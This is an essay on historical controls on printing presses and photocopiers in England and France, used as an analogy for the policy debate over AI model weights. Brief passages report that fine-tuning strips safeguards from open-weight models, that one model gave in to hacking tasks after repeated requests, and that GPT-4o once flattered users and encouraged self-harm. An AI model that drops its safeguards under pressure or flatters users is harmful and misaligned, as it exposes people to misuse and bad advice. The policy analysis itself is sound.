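# Controls on copying machines, from printing presses to photocopiers, and what they suggest about controlling AI model weights

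## Copying machines, model weights and the points where copying can be controlled

Controls on copying machines are rules about who may own, use or supply the equipment that reproduces texts. Governments have relied on them for about four centuries. England and France limited the number of printers, and in the twentieth century communist governments registered typewriters and kept photocopiers behind locked doors. The officials who wrote these rules mostly wanted to keep certain texts from readers, and controlling the machines looked like the easiest way to do it.

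A similar argument has arisen over artificial intelligence. An AI model's core is its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Developers store these numbers in files, and anyone who has the files can copy them perfectly and cheaply. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, while others offer closed models, keeping the weights private and letting users send requests to their servers. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how far to limit proliferation, the spread of a capability to more holders through release, theft, imitation or independent development.

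### Why rulers turned to the machine

Officials can control printing presses more easily than manuscripts or ideas. An idea has no physical location, and one person can hide a manuscript in a coat or copy it with a pen. A press stands in a room, takes a carpenter and a smith to build, and needs metal type and trained workers to run, so officials can find, count and destroy presses. England's *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* states that there was "no surer meanes" of preventing seditious and heretical books than reducing the number of presses and regulating the printing trade.

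The Licensing Act 1662 was passed in the aftermath of civil war, two years after Charles II recovered the throne. His government could already ban a particular book or arrest the people who had made it, but as Deazley (2008) points out in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*, the Crown wanted to check texts before anyone printed them. The king's Secretary of State told the House of Commons that "the exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had helped to cause the rebellion, and asked the House to act quickly. The bill became law nine days later.

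The photocopier revived the worry three hundred years later. Until the middle of the twentieth century, the only ways to make a few copies of a document were slow or produced poor results. Smithsonian Magazine's *How the Photocopier Changed the Way We Worked—and Played* dates the change to 1959, when Xerox released the 914, a 648-pound machine that could make a copy in seven seconds. Americans had been making 20 million copies a year, and by 1966 they were making 14 billion. Daniel Ellsberg used a copier to reproduce the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War, and the Soviet government tightly controlled access to copiers.

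Those figures also suggest that a ruler who took away the machine could hope to slow copying to the speed of handwriting, but not to stop it.

### The five control points

A control point is a place where someone can stop or trace copying. Writers on AI policy call it a "chokepoint". Export controls forbid sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad without a licence. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they can still work on AI, but only at the right chokepoints. Copying in general has five control points, and the 1662 Act used all of them.

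The original is whatever the copyist copies from. Under the Act, a printer had to get an official's approval of the text before setting it in type, which is known as pre-publication licensing. The official could keep a copy so that nobody could quietly change the text afterwards.

In printing, the copying machine is the press. The 1662 Act limited most master printers, the men who ran their own printing houses, to two presses each.

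Materials are what the machine consumes or cannot work without. A printing press needed type, and before casting any, a type founder had to give the customer's name to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers.

Copying can be controlled through the operator, the person who runs the machine. The 1662 Act let the number of master printers fall, by death or otherwise, to twenty, and it required anyone allowed a press to give a £300 bond as a guarantee that they would print only licensed books.

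Distribution covers everything that happens to a copy after it is made. One control on distribution required importers to bring foreign books in through the port of London, where customs officers held the bales until a scholar chosen by the bishops had inspected them.

These points differ greatly in how many people an official has to watch. Twenty printers with two presses each have forty presses, and a handful of inspectors could visit them all, along with those of the king's printers, the universities and a few exceptions. Distribution involves far more people. Roger L'Estrange, whom the Crown made its Surveyor of the Press in 1663, got the post because of a pamphlet he wrote on regulating the trade. *Press as a Hostile Power*, an old newspaper article about that pamphlet, lists the people L'Estrange wanted to restrict. The list runs from type founders, smiths and joiners through bookbinders,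 hawkers, peddlers and ballad singers to coachmen, boatmen and sailors. Controlling distribution this way would mean supervising a good part of the working population, which helps explain why the press was the more attractive target.

### Preventing, tracing and slowing

People who argue about whether a control "worked" often have different aims in mind. Pre-publication licensing, for example, aims to prevent copies from existing at all, so a single illegal edition counts against it.

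Tracing means finding out who made a copy after it exists. The 1662 Act required printers to put their names on everything they printed. Printers who disobeyed could lose the books and have their presses wrecked. Under registration, the authorities record who holds each machine, often with a sample of its output, so that they can match a page to its source. Researchers are trying to do something comparable for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with advisers from over 30 countries, describes how developers can put a distinctive pattern into a model's weights and look for it later in copies. Making the pattern survive when somebody modifies the model is still an unsolved problem. Tracing also does little against people beyond the reach of the law, such as a printer in Amsterdam or a programmer abroad.

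The third aim is delay. A government may accept that a text or a capability will get out but still want it to get out later, to fewer people, or at greater expense. One such delay is the time open-weight AI models take to match closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the two on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. The best open-weight model tested, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, in which defenders who have the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. AISI did not examine what causes the gap, which leaves open whether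 any rule could lengthen it.

A control can fail at the first aim and still do quite well at the third. Smuggled books are proof that prevention failed, but they are much weaker evidence of how many readers went without, or for how long.

### What model weights are

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small processing units joined by a very large number of connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In training, the developer feeds the network examples (text, images, sound), and whenever the network gets something wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that it will do better. After billions or trillions of examples, the network has a general ability to handle new material. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate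 that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running a model is separate from training it. A computer uses the weights, without changing them, to turn a request into an answer. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can do this without repeating or paying for the training. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it briefly again on chosen examples, to make it better at a task such as legal drafting or to change how it responds to certain requests.

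AI models range from fully closed to fully open. Some developers give outsiders no access to a model, some offer it only through an app or an interface that other software can call, some publish the weights, and a few also publish the training data and code. People often call any downloadable model "open source", though most developers of such models don't release the training data or code. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models in September 2026 were Chinese, among them Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash.

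A developer's options for correcting a mistake depend on where the model's weights are kept. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because copies they had already downloaded would keep working even if OpenAI stopped offering the file.

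Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one so that it acquires similar abilities. This can be done with only the existing model's answers, without copying its weights.

### The case for limits and the case for openness

People who want to limit the spread of weights begin with the risk of misuse. A closed model's developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and ban users. With an open-weight model, the user can switch off any external filter, and fine-tuning can undo the refusals that the developer trained in. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. When one open-weight model refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers only had to ask again a few times.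 Theft could put closed models in the same position. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and a thief has no reputation or licence to protect. Nobody can recall weights once they are out, so advocates of limits want the decision about whether to restrict them made beforehand.

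One argument for leaving weights free is that some research on how models reason internally is impossible without them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for open weights. It was written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, which has a stake in the answer as the company behind GLM-5.2. The paper adds that outsiders can check a developer's claims, that small firms can build on a model they could never afford to train, and that hospitals or ministries can keep sensitive data on their own premises. Communities whose languages the large companies neglect can also adapt a model themselves. Open-weight models can be cheaper to use as well. On AISI's figures, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed models and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although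 DeepSeek's model also got less far. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made lower costs part of its appeal to lawmakers in December 2026. All these arguments reflect a worry about power, that if a few firms in a few countries hold all the capable models, everyone else will use AI on those firms' terms.

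A hospital values an open-weight model partly because no supplier can alter it or take it away, and the same property alarms people who worry about a criminal having the file. The dispute therefore tends to be about which models are dangerous enough for that risk to outweigh the benefit. Bengio and colleagues describe one test, marginal risk, which measures how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. They also point out its weakness, that many small increases can add up to a large one. Few participants want to treat every model alike. Tse and colleagues confine their framework to models near the frontier of dangerous capability, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that a leading developer of closed models and a chipmaker both oppose a general ban.

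### Text or machine

How much the history of presses and photocopiers can teach about controlling model weights depends on what sort of thing weights are. In some ways they resemble a text. They are a string of symbols in a file, a copy is as good as the original, and people can publish, study or smuggle them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include the free-speech protections of the US First Amendment either way. If weights are treated as a text, computers take the place of the press, and old rules about presses apply mainly to chips and data centres.

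Yet hardly anyone wants weights in order to read them. People run them to produce new writing or computer code. An official can read a book to learn what it contains but has to guess what a press will print, which is why the English law required a copy of the book but a £300 bond for the press. Weights resemble a press in this respect, but building a second press took a carpenter, a smith and a founder, any of whom might talk, whereas a second set of weights can be copied directly from the first. It is therefore unclear whether weights are more like a text or more like the machine that copies texts.

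## Licensing printers and presses in England, 1557 to 1799

### A guild with a monopoly to protect

English governments controlled printing mainly through the printing trade itself. In 1557 Mary I granted a charter to the Stationers' Company. The charter confined printing to the Company's members and holders of a royal licence, and it allowed the Company's officers to search for illegal books. The arrangement gave members a monopoly and provided the Crown, at no expense, with inspectors who knew the trade.

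The Crown also sold or gave a few printers the sole right to print particular books. According to *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (Deazley, 2008), London had close to 200 printers in 1577, but no more than ten men held the rights to the best-selling books, such as Bibles, almanacs, law books and the Latin grammar. The other printers complained that they could not feed their families, and some of them printed the protected books anyway. Their leader, John Wolfe, went to prison for insisting that anyone could print any lawful book, whatever the queen commanded. He dropped his opposition when the Company admitted him and gave him a share in the rights to the ABC and the catechism.

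In May 1586 the rights-holders asked the Privy Council, the queen's ministers, for protection. They argued that heresy and treason would spread if anyone could print, and that the remedy was to let "onlie knowne men" do it. They were defending their income, but the argument made sense to a government with few officials, because prosperous printers with something to lose were easier to watch than a crowd of poor ones.

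Seven weeks later the Star Chamber, a royal court of councillors and judges that sat without a jury, issued a new decree on printing. *Proclamation against Erroneous Books*, a collection of Tudor orders, gives its main terms. Owners had to report every press to the Company within ten days or lose it and spend a year in prison. They could keep presses only in London, apart from one each in Oxford and Cambridge, and only where the Company's searchers could see them. The decree also covered rollers and other devices for printing ballads, pictures and patterned paper. Nobody could start a new press until the number of printers had fallen to a level that the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London thought suitable. The two bishops also had to approve texts before anyone printed them.

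Official approval had been rare until then. Deazley reports that in 1585 only 13 per cent of the works in the Company's register had a note that an official had authorised them.

### The Marprelate press

The best-documented evasion of the decree began two years later, with a series of pamphlets published under the pen name "Martin Marprelate". They mocked the bishops on behalf of Presbyterians, Protestants who wanted a church without bishops. *Illicit Printing in Early Modern England, 1588-1637* (Clayton, 2022) describes how the pamphlets were produced, drawing on earlier scholarship and on confessions that officials collected. John Penry, a minister, owned the press, which he had acquired from a Dutchman. Robert Waldegrave, who had long experience of illegal printing, ran it.

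The printers started in Elizabeth Crane's manor house at East Molesey, across the river from the royal palace of Hampton Court. Waldegrave finished a thousand copies of the first tract there in October 1588. Officials were soon looking for the press, so in November the printers took it apart, hid it in a cart and paid a tenant farmer fifty shillings to move it to Fawsley Hall in Northamptonshire. Waldegrave printed the second tract there in a locked room, while pretending to examine the owner's title deeds. By January the press had moved again, to the house of the owner's nephew. Waldegrave printed at least two thousand more items, then left, complaining about the working conditions.

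Penry's group did not find another printer until July. John Hodgkins hired two assistants, for £20 and £8 a year plus board, and they printed two tracts at Wolston in Warwickshire. Fearing discovery, Hodgkins moved the type and supplies by cart to Warrington, six days away, where another press was ready. As the men unloaded the cart, a case of type fell and burst open in front of a crowd. News spread, and the Earl of Derby's agents tracked the printers to a rented house in Manchester and caught them at work. After that, Penry and his ally Job Throkmorton began the last tract at Wolston themselves, and Waldegrave came back to finish it.

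Selling the tracts took more people than printing them. A Northampton bookbinder stitched the sheets, and a cobbler named Humphrey Newman carried most of the copies to London, once disguising them as a pack of leather. Newman paid 6d a copy and the tracts sold for 9d, so helpers could profit without sharing Martin's opinions. The bookbinder later became the investigators' main informant.

The search for the press hampered the printers, who moved repeatedly, lost their first printer and produced nothing for months. But the register of presses did not help anyone find a press that its owner had never reported, and the Manchester workshop was discovered only because someone dropped a case of type.

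### An underground trade

Over the next fifty years illegal printing became a regular part of the London book trade. Clayton follows the printer William Jones and the publisher Michael Sparke, who also ran lawful businesses and did not need a press in a country house. Sparke sent forbidden texts to established London printers, usually for runs of one or two thousand copies, and refused to name the printers to the authorities. Counting presses did little to stop a registered printer from doing illegal work between legal jobs.

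Booksellers had other ways round the rules. In 1629 Nathaniel Butter wanted to publish a bishop's book with the licenser's cuts restored, so he took the full text to a respectable printer and assured him that it was "all lawfully licensed". The following year officials questioned four booksellers about a pamphlet, and all of them said that an unknown porter had left a parcel of copies while they were out. Licensers could be corrupt too. Sparke told Parliament in 1628 that one licenser sometimes took £5 a book, or a beaver hat.

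Dutch printers supplied many of the smuggled books. Crews would run a ship onto a sandbank, send the passengers away and unload the forbidden goods into small boats. A customs officer, John Egerton, offered to ignore one importer's parcels for £50 a year or a single payment of £300. English monopolies made the trade more profitable because Dutch Bibles were cheaper than English ones. Clayton argues that the routes smugglers developed for Bibles later carried political pamphlets.

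William Laud, who became Bishop of London in 1628 and Archbishop of Canterbury in 1633, spent about ten years trying to break up this trade. His officials questioned the same small group repeatedly and learned a little more each time. They made their biggest advance in 1633, when a prosecution over *Histriomastix*, William Prynne's attack on stage plays, gave them access to Sparke's accounts. These listed fifty-seven booksellers who had taken copies, thirty-nine of them in London and the rest as far away as Exeter, Norwich and Manchester. The list left out several of Sparke's known dealers. One of his later associates, Peter Ince, sold forbidden books in Chester from a shop beneath the mayor's office.

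Investigators also compared damaged letters in illegal pamphlets with a suspect's type, a method historians still use to identify secret printers. Most of this evidence comes from people who were caught. Clayton notes that some campaigns escaped detection and left few records, and his study leaves out Catholic printing. The surviving cases therefore probably make the authorities look more successful than they were.

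### The decree of 1637 and the collapse of 1641

Laud's investigations contributed to a much longer Star Chamber decree in July 1637. Rushworth's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637* gives all thirty-three clauses. The decree named the twenty master printers and four type founders who could work in London. Anyone else who set up a press faced the pillory and a whipping through the city. One clause blamed much of the "secret Printing in Corners" on unemployed journeymen (trained printers who worked for wages) and ordered the master printers to give them jobs. Limiting the number of printing houses can only have made that unemployment worse.

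Historians disagree about whose interests the decree served. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637*, treats it as the high point of the Stationers' power and quotes the view that almost all of it served their monopolies. Clayton counts at least nineteen clauses directed against illegal printing, importing or selling. The drafting history gives Clayton some support, because Laud kept a clause that the Company's clerk opposed. It required a new licence for every reprint, even of a book that officials had already approved. The clerk protested that most presses would have to stand idle and that printers would turn to secret or foreign printing.

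The decree worked best against people whom officials could reach. Laud's advisers left Jones off the list of permitted printers, the church court of High Commission fined him £2,000, and illegal printing in London declined. Printers in the Netherlands then took up much of the work. One produced ten thousand copies in English of an account of the punishment of Prynne and two other authors. Laud's agent in Amsterdam persuaded the city's magistrates to act, but the printers had gone to other Dutch towns. By 1640 London had a new secret press, which made its pamphlets look Dutch and produced about eighteen titles.

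In July 1641 Parliament, by then in open conflict with Charles I, abolished the Star Chamber and the High Commission, the courts that had enforced the decree. Historians have often attributed the increase in pamphlets in these years to the end of censorship. Clayton gives more weight to the underground trade, which already had printers and sellers in place, and to the political excitement of 1640, when the king called his first parliament in eleven years. The increase began before the courts were abolished, which suggests that their abolition was not the only cause.

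Parliament soon wanted its own controls and brought back licensing in 1643. The poet John Milton, who later worked as a licenser himself, argued in *Areopagitica* (1644) that licensing would keep useful books from readers and still fail to stop harmful ones. As Kazan (2023) explains in *Liberating the Press*, Milton proposed registering the printer's name instead, so that harmful books could be punished under the law after publication.

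### How the 1662 Act worked

The Licensing Act of 1662 put most of the 1637 decree into an act of Parliament, with milder penalties and without the rule on reprints. It combined controls on the text, the printer and the equipment.

A London bookseller who wanted to publish a medical book in 1663 first had to get the manuscript approved by an appointee of the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London. Judges approved law books, and the secretaries of state approved books on history and politics. After approval, the bookseller entered the title in the Stationers' register, which also protected the book from rival editions.

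The bookseller then needed a printer with permission to work. The Act capped the number of master printers and allowed only four type founders. When a printer or founder died or lost his place, the archbishop and the bishop chose a successor. Former heads of the Company could keep three presses instead of the usual two. The printer's £300 bond needed sureties, people who promised to pay if he didn't, so they also had a reason to discourage illegal work.

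Section IX of the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* required joiners and carpenters who made presses, and smiths who forged the ironwork, to name their customers to the Company, as type founders had to. Anyone who imported type or bought printing equipment also had to notify the Company, and a landlord had to report letting even a cellar to a printer. Each failure carried a £5 fine, half of which went to whoever brought the case. These rules were meant to expose a secret press through its suppliers before it had printed anything, much as governments now try to control AI computing through chipmakers. But presses lasted for decades, and one printer could sell an old press to another without involving a joiner or smith who would have to report it.

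The authorities also searched for printing that the paperwork missed. The king's messengers, if they had a warrant, and the heads of the Stationers' Company could enter a building with a constable, demand to see the licence for whatever was being printed, and seize unlicensed books and the people printing them. They needed special permission to search the houses of peers or of people in other trades. This left a gap, because anyone hiding a press had good reason to keep it outside a printing house.

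### Why L'Estrange distrusted the Stationers

In his 1663 pamphlet, Roger L'Estrange gave seven reasons for not trusting the Stationers to enforce the Act. The main one was a conflict of interest, since the men searching for illegal books belonged to the trade that printed and sold them. Kazan reports that L'Estrange could point to a flood of seditious books since 1660, for which the Company had prosecuted one bookseller and fined none. He wanted six government surveyors to take over. He also wanted to extend the rules to other trades whose presses could print books. The 1586 decree had tried to deal with the same risk by including rollers and other devices in its rules.

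The Stationers searched keenly for unauthorized copies of their members' books, but less keenly for seditious books, because those sold well and mostly harmed the government. Printers and booksellers also disagreed over how many printers there should be. Booksellers wanted many competing for their business, while printers wanted few. In 1663 the printers asked the king for a separate company, arguing that they would then have a reason to expose dangerous books. One historian whom Kazan quotes reads this as a veiled threat to go on "printing treason" unless the king gave them a monopoly.

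The king refused to let the printers form their own company, but he made L'Estrange a licenser as well as Surveyor. According to Deazley, responsibility for suppressing unlicensed books moved from the Stationers' Company towards the Surveyor and the secretaries of state. The government still needed the Stationers, who knew the printers and their premises.

The clearest measure of compliance comes from 1668, six years after the Act passed. The bibliographer D. F. McKenzie examined 458 of the 491 items then known to survive from that year and found a licence printed in only 52 of them, about one in nine. Most of the rest were not secret or seditious, and books published under a royal patent did not need a licence. The licensers were unpaid and often did not finish reading a submission. One complained of having to read for six or eight hours a day.

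Kazan follows earlier historians in concluding that the government never meant to license everything. A missing licence gave officials an easy charge to bring against a book they disliked for other reasons. By that standard, the Act was more useful than McKenzie's count implies. But the Crown had wanted it for checking texts before they were printed, and it had become a tool for punishing selected publishers afterwards.

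### The lapses of 1679 and 1695

Parliament had passed the Act for only two years and had to keep renewing it. It expired in 1679, during a crisis over whether the king's Catholic brother, James, should inherit the throne. Charles II tried to replace part of it with a proclamation against unlicensed newsbooks. Parliament revived the Act in 1685, after James had become king, and renewed it again in 1693.

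By then the philosopher John Locke had begun to press his friend Edward Clarke, an MP, to consider the interests of book buyers. Most of his objections concerned the book trade. The Stationers had a monopoly on the ancient Latin authors, and Locke complained that their editions were badly printed and too expensive. He thought it absurd for anyone to own the works of writers who had died before printing existed, and suggested that rights in newer books should end 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first printing. He called the Company's members "dull wretches" and gave much more space to its failings than to the "liberty to print", which he also defended.

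In February 1695 the Commons dropped the Act from a list of laws to renew, without a vote. The House of Lords put it back, and Clarke presented the Lords with the Commons' reasons for refusing to renew it. The Commons argued that the Act had "in no wise answered the end for which it was made", and that the ordinary courts could punish treasonable books. They also objected to the restraint on trade, the Stationers' abuse of their powers and the monopoly on classical authors. They mentioned the danger that a new licenser might become oppressive, but made no general case for a free press. The Lords gave way in April, and the Act expired in May.

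The nineteenth-century historian Macaulay remarked that the Commons had brought about a revolution without discussing the principle. The Commons' list of arguments may not give every motive, since they wrote it to persuade the Lords. Kazan points out that people had been making most of these arguments for decades and looks for what had changed by 1695. Doubt had grown about the king's right to grant monopolies, and the new system of government borrowing depended on lenders getting reliable news. Both changes fit the timing, but it is hard to show how much either influenced individual members.

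Keeping licensing while abolishing the monopoly would have been difficult. The government had granted the Stationers their monopoly in return for searching for illegal books, and without it they would have had little reason to help.

### Printing after 1695

Printing spread quickly after the Act expired. Kazan gives figures, mostly from earlier historians, of 50 presses in London in 1695 and 150 ten years later. The Act had confined printing to London, York, Oxford and Cambridge, but a printer was working in Bristol in the month it expired, and others followed in Shrewsbury in 1696 and Exeter in 1698. The official *London Gazette* was the only newspaper at the start of 1695. Three competitors were in wide circulation by the end of that year, and by 1704 newspapers were selling 44,000 copies a week. By the mid-1720s about two dozen papers had started outside London.

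The end of the Act clearly allowed printing to begin in towns where it had been illegal. It only partly explains the growth in London, where war, party conflict and new financial markets also created demand for news. Still, the number of presses tripled within ten years, which suggests that the old limits had held back ordinary printing, although they had never stopped determined pamphleteers.

The government could still prosecute authors and printers for seditious libel, and from 1712 it taxed newspapers. Some people wanted stricter controls, but licensing had lost much of its appeal. Daniel Defoe's 1704 pamphlet *An Essay on the Regulation of the Press* (Renascence Editions) accepted that the law should restrain authors but warned that a general stop to printing would "make Instruction Contraband". England never again fixed the number of printers, while France kept its own limits until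 1870.

### The register of 1799

Parliament began requiring presses to be registered again during the war with revolutionary France. The Unlawful Societies Act of July 1799 banned several radical organisations by name, including the United Irishmen and the London Corresponding Society, whose members had spread their ideas through cheap pamphlets. It also required anyone who owned a press or printing type to notify the local clerk of the peace, who kept the records of the county's magistrates. Type founders and press makers also had to register and keep a record of their customers. Printers had to put their name and address on what they printed, and keep a copy for six months with the name of the person who had ordered it.

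These rules were close to Milton's idea of making printers answerable after publication. The clerk had to issue a certificate to anyone who gave notice, whatever their politics. The Act did not limit the number of presses or require anyone to approve a text in advance. Magistrates could get a warrant to search for an unregistered press, and they could start an investigation with the printer's name on a pamphlet.

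The Act made lawful printers easier to trace, but it also let informers profit from harmless mistakes. A printer who left an address off a handbill could owe £20 for every copy. Parliament reduced the penalties in 1811. Registration did little to stop publishers who were willing to be identified. In the 1830s Henry Hetherington put his name on the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a radical weekly that he sold without paying the newspaper tax, and kept publishing it despite going to prison. Parliament abolished the register of presses in 1869 but kept the rule that printers must put their name and address on their work.

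## France's limit on printers and the trade in smuggled books, 1686 to 1870

### Thirty-six printing shops

France fixed the number of its printers later than England did but kept the limit much longer. According to the University of Utah library, licensing began in 1667, when Louis XIV's minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert banned new printers. A royal edict of 1686 then limited Paris to thirty-six printing shops. Juratic's *Paris et le livre au siècle des Lumières* traces the policy to the Fronde, the civil wars of Louis's childhood, which had produced a flood of pamphlets. Nobody could become a master printer until the number had fallen to thirty-six, and after that the sons and sons-in-law of existing masters had first claim on any vacancy.

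The crown extended these rules to the rest of the kingdom. According to *The legislative and regulatory framework* (2020), a decree of 1704 allowed nine printers in Lower Normandy, four of them in Caen. Another decree in 1739 gave Avranches a printer and ended printing in Saint-Lô, Sées, Valognes and Vire. The 1704 decree had allowed no printers in those four towns, which suggests that some had worked there despite it.

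Officials suspected the smallest shops of taking illegal work to survive, and the edict got rid of them. By Juratic's figures, Paris had about fifty printers at the start of the eighteenth century and thirty-six on the eve of the Revolution, while the average shop grew from four presses to nearly ten. The total number of presses therefore rose from roughly 200 to 350. The limit left the police with fewer printers to watch but did not stop printing capacity from growing.

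The French code of 1723 required every Paris printing shop to have at least four presses and nine sets of type, whereas England had allowed most master printers only two presses. Darnton (1971) writes in *Reading, Writing, and Publishing in Eighteenth-Century France* that officers of the booksellers' and printers' guild were supposed to inspect each shop every three months. Like the London Stationers, the guild searched for illegal printing in return for a monopoly, and it also examined books arriving in Paris.

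Darnton thinks most French guild members kept their side of this bargain. A mastership belonged in practice to a family, and a printer caught with a forbidden book could lose the mastership on top of the ordinary punishment. Selling prayer books under a royal monopoly earned less than selling a secret edition of Voltaire, but it was much safer.

Applicants for a licence had to convince officials that they would behave. *Argument density and argument diversity in the licence applications* (2002) gives the example of Defay, a printer's son in Dijon, who applied in 1780 with a certificate from his parish priest. The local police chief added that Defay's conduct was irreproachable, which then probably meant he would stay out of the clandestine book trade.

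### Books that officials could not openly approve

From 1701 almost every book printed in France, including reprints of old ones, needed approval before publication. A censor read the manuscript and reported to the director of the book trade. The chancellor, the king's chief legal officer, then decided whether to approve it. Most approved books also received a privilege, the exclusive right to publish them for a fixed time. By 1777 even the easiest cases took at least six steps, and authors could buy a guide to the procedure.

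The printer had to reproduce the permission in the book, so every approved work carried the crown's endorsement. This was awkward when a censor thought a book harmless enough to sell but too controversial to recommend. Before Louis XIV died in 1715, officials had begun issuing "tacit permissions" for such cases. A censor still read the text and the guild still recorded the decision, but the permission did not appear in the book, and nobody had to answer publicly for granting it. Most of these books carried a false foreign address. Officials also made less formal arrangements, down to an understanding that the police would ignore a particular title.

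Tacit permissions became common after 1750, when Guillaume-Chrétien de Malesherbes took charge of the book trade. He even helped Rousseau find a publisher for *Émile*, which had no permission of any kind. The Paris bookseller Duchesne published it in 1762 under the name of Jean Néaulme of The Hague. The Parlement of Paris, the city's high court, condemned the book at once, and Rousseau fled to avoid arrest.

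The police were similarly flexible with street sellers. The law allowed 120 hawkers, each with a metal badge. Many more worked without one, and by the 1750s the city's police chief had decided to tolerate and monitor them. His successor issued rules in 1768 for hawkers "sous le manteau" (under the cloak), in effect regulating an illegal trade. Four inspectors of the book trade watched the sellers and the shops. One of them, Joseph d'Hémery, compiled notes on the printers and booksellers working in Paris in 1752.

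These concessions let Paris publishers print books that would otherwise have gone to foreign competitors. Juratic points out that they also accustomed respectable booksellers to using false addresses and breaking rules with the consent of the officials in charge of those rules.

### From a Swiss press to a Paris reader

Printers outside France supplied books that were too offensive for even a tacit permission, as well as books that infringed a Paris publisher's privilege. The best records of this business come from the Société typographique de Neuchâtel (STN), a publisher and wholesaler founded in 1769 in a small Swiss principality near the French border. About 50,000 of its letters survive, and the historian Robert Darnton began studying them in 1965. Reprinting French books was generally legal in Neuchâtel because no international copyright existed (Darnton 2021, *An Enterprise of Solid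 Gold*). The difficulty was getting the books to French readers.

A sale usually began with a catalogue. The STN printed one for its ordinary stock, with its name and address on it. For forbidden works it circulated a handwritten list headed "livres philosophiques", the trade's name for anything that offended church, state or morals. The list included both Rousseau's *Social Contract* and pornographic novels. Booksellers could not return unsold copies, so they ordered a few at a time, seldom more than a dozen of one title. One regular customer was Rigaud of Montpellier, whose purchase of Voltaire's *Questions sur l'Encyclopédie* is the main example in Darnton (1982), *What is the History of Books?* Rigaud often ordered the same book from two or three Swiss publishers, partly in case customs officers confiscated one shipment.

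The STN typically printed about a thousand copies of a book and exchanged a hundred or more for other publishers' books. It shipped its books as unbound sheets packed in bales, which made smuggling easier. Brown notes in *‘A Literary Tour de France’ by Robert Darnton review* that packers could hide the sheets of a banned book among those of innocent ones.

Darnton's 1971 essay names people at almost every stage of the route, so we can trace how a crate of books might have reached Paris. Mule drivers took it over the Jura mountains for 12 livres a quintal (a hundred French pounds, or about 49 kilograms) and a stiff drink. Merchants on either side of the border paid the drivers and gave bribes to agents of the General Tax Farm, the private company that collected the king's customs duties. Some carriers guaranteed safe passage, a service the trade called "insurance".

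Waggoners then drove the crate to a storehouse such as the Cheval Rouge, an inn outside Lyon. A Lyon dealer named Revol charged 5 livres a quintal to get it through the local guild. The smugglers needed his help because the crate travelled under a customs permit called an *acquit à caution*, which protected it from inspection between the border and its destination. There, an official bookseller had to examine the contents, sign the back of the permit and return it. A bookseller working with the smugglers could sign without examining anything. The crate could then continue towards Paris as a domestic shipment, which nobody inspected on the road.

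The books stopped at Versailles, where a widow called Madame La Noue kept a warehouse near the royal palace. Hawkers such as Cugnet and his wife carried them into Paris in small quantities. Other smugglers hid books in their breeches, in trunks with false bottoms and even in the coach of the city's police chief. Finally, dealers such as the Desauges, a father and son who had both been imprisoned in the Bastille, sold the books to readers.

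Revol told the STN that he had risked his liberty, life, health, money and reputation for it. He described crossing flooded rivers at night and recovering twelve bales from customs agents at gunpoint. He was defending his bill at the time, so he had reason to exaggerate.

The two recorded charges, for the mountain crossing and for Revol's services, come to 17 livres a quintal. In September 1771 the government put a duty of 60 livres a quintal on imported French and Latin books. If the smugglers' prices were similar that year, smuggling even a harmless book was much cheaper than declaring it. The government cut the duty to 20 livres within three months and abolished it in 1775.

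### Why a limit at home helped printers abroad

Dozens of publishers worked just outside France, from Amsterdam through the Rhineland and Switzerland to Avignon, which belonged to the pope. French inspectors could not enter their shops, and the publishers had no French licence to lose. Jean-Charles-Pierre Lenoir, the Paris police chief under Louis XVI, complained that he could reach only the people who sold scandalous pamphlets. He locked hawkers in the Bastille, but they were poor, often did not know who had written or printed the pamphlets, and did not seem much ashamed of going to prison.

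The Paris monopoly also made foreign books more attractive. A memorandum to the government estimated that the publisher Charles-Joseph Panckoucke would have to charge 11 livres a volume for his new encyclopedia to cover his costs, while a Swiss pirate could sell the same volume in Paris for 6 livres and make a profit of 40 to 50 per cent. The anonymous writer was arguing against the Swiss and may have chosen a striking case, but pirates did have lower costs. They did not pay authors, and they saved on margins, illustrations and expensive type. From 1771 the Swiss also paid less for French paper, because the French government taxed paper used at home but not exports. By one estimate, a ream of good French paper cost 11 livres in Paris and 8 in Switzerland.

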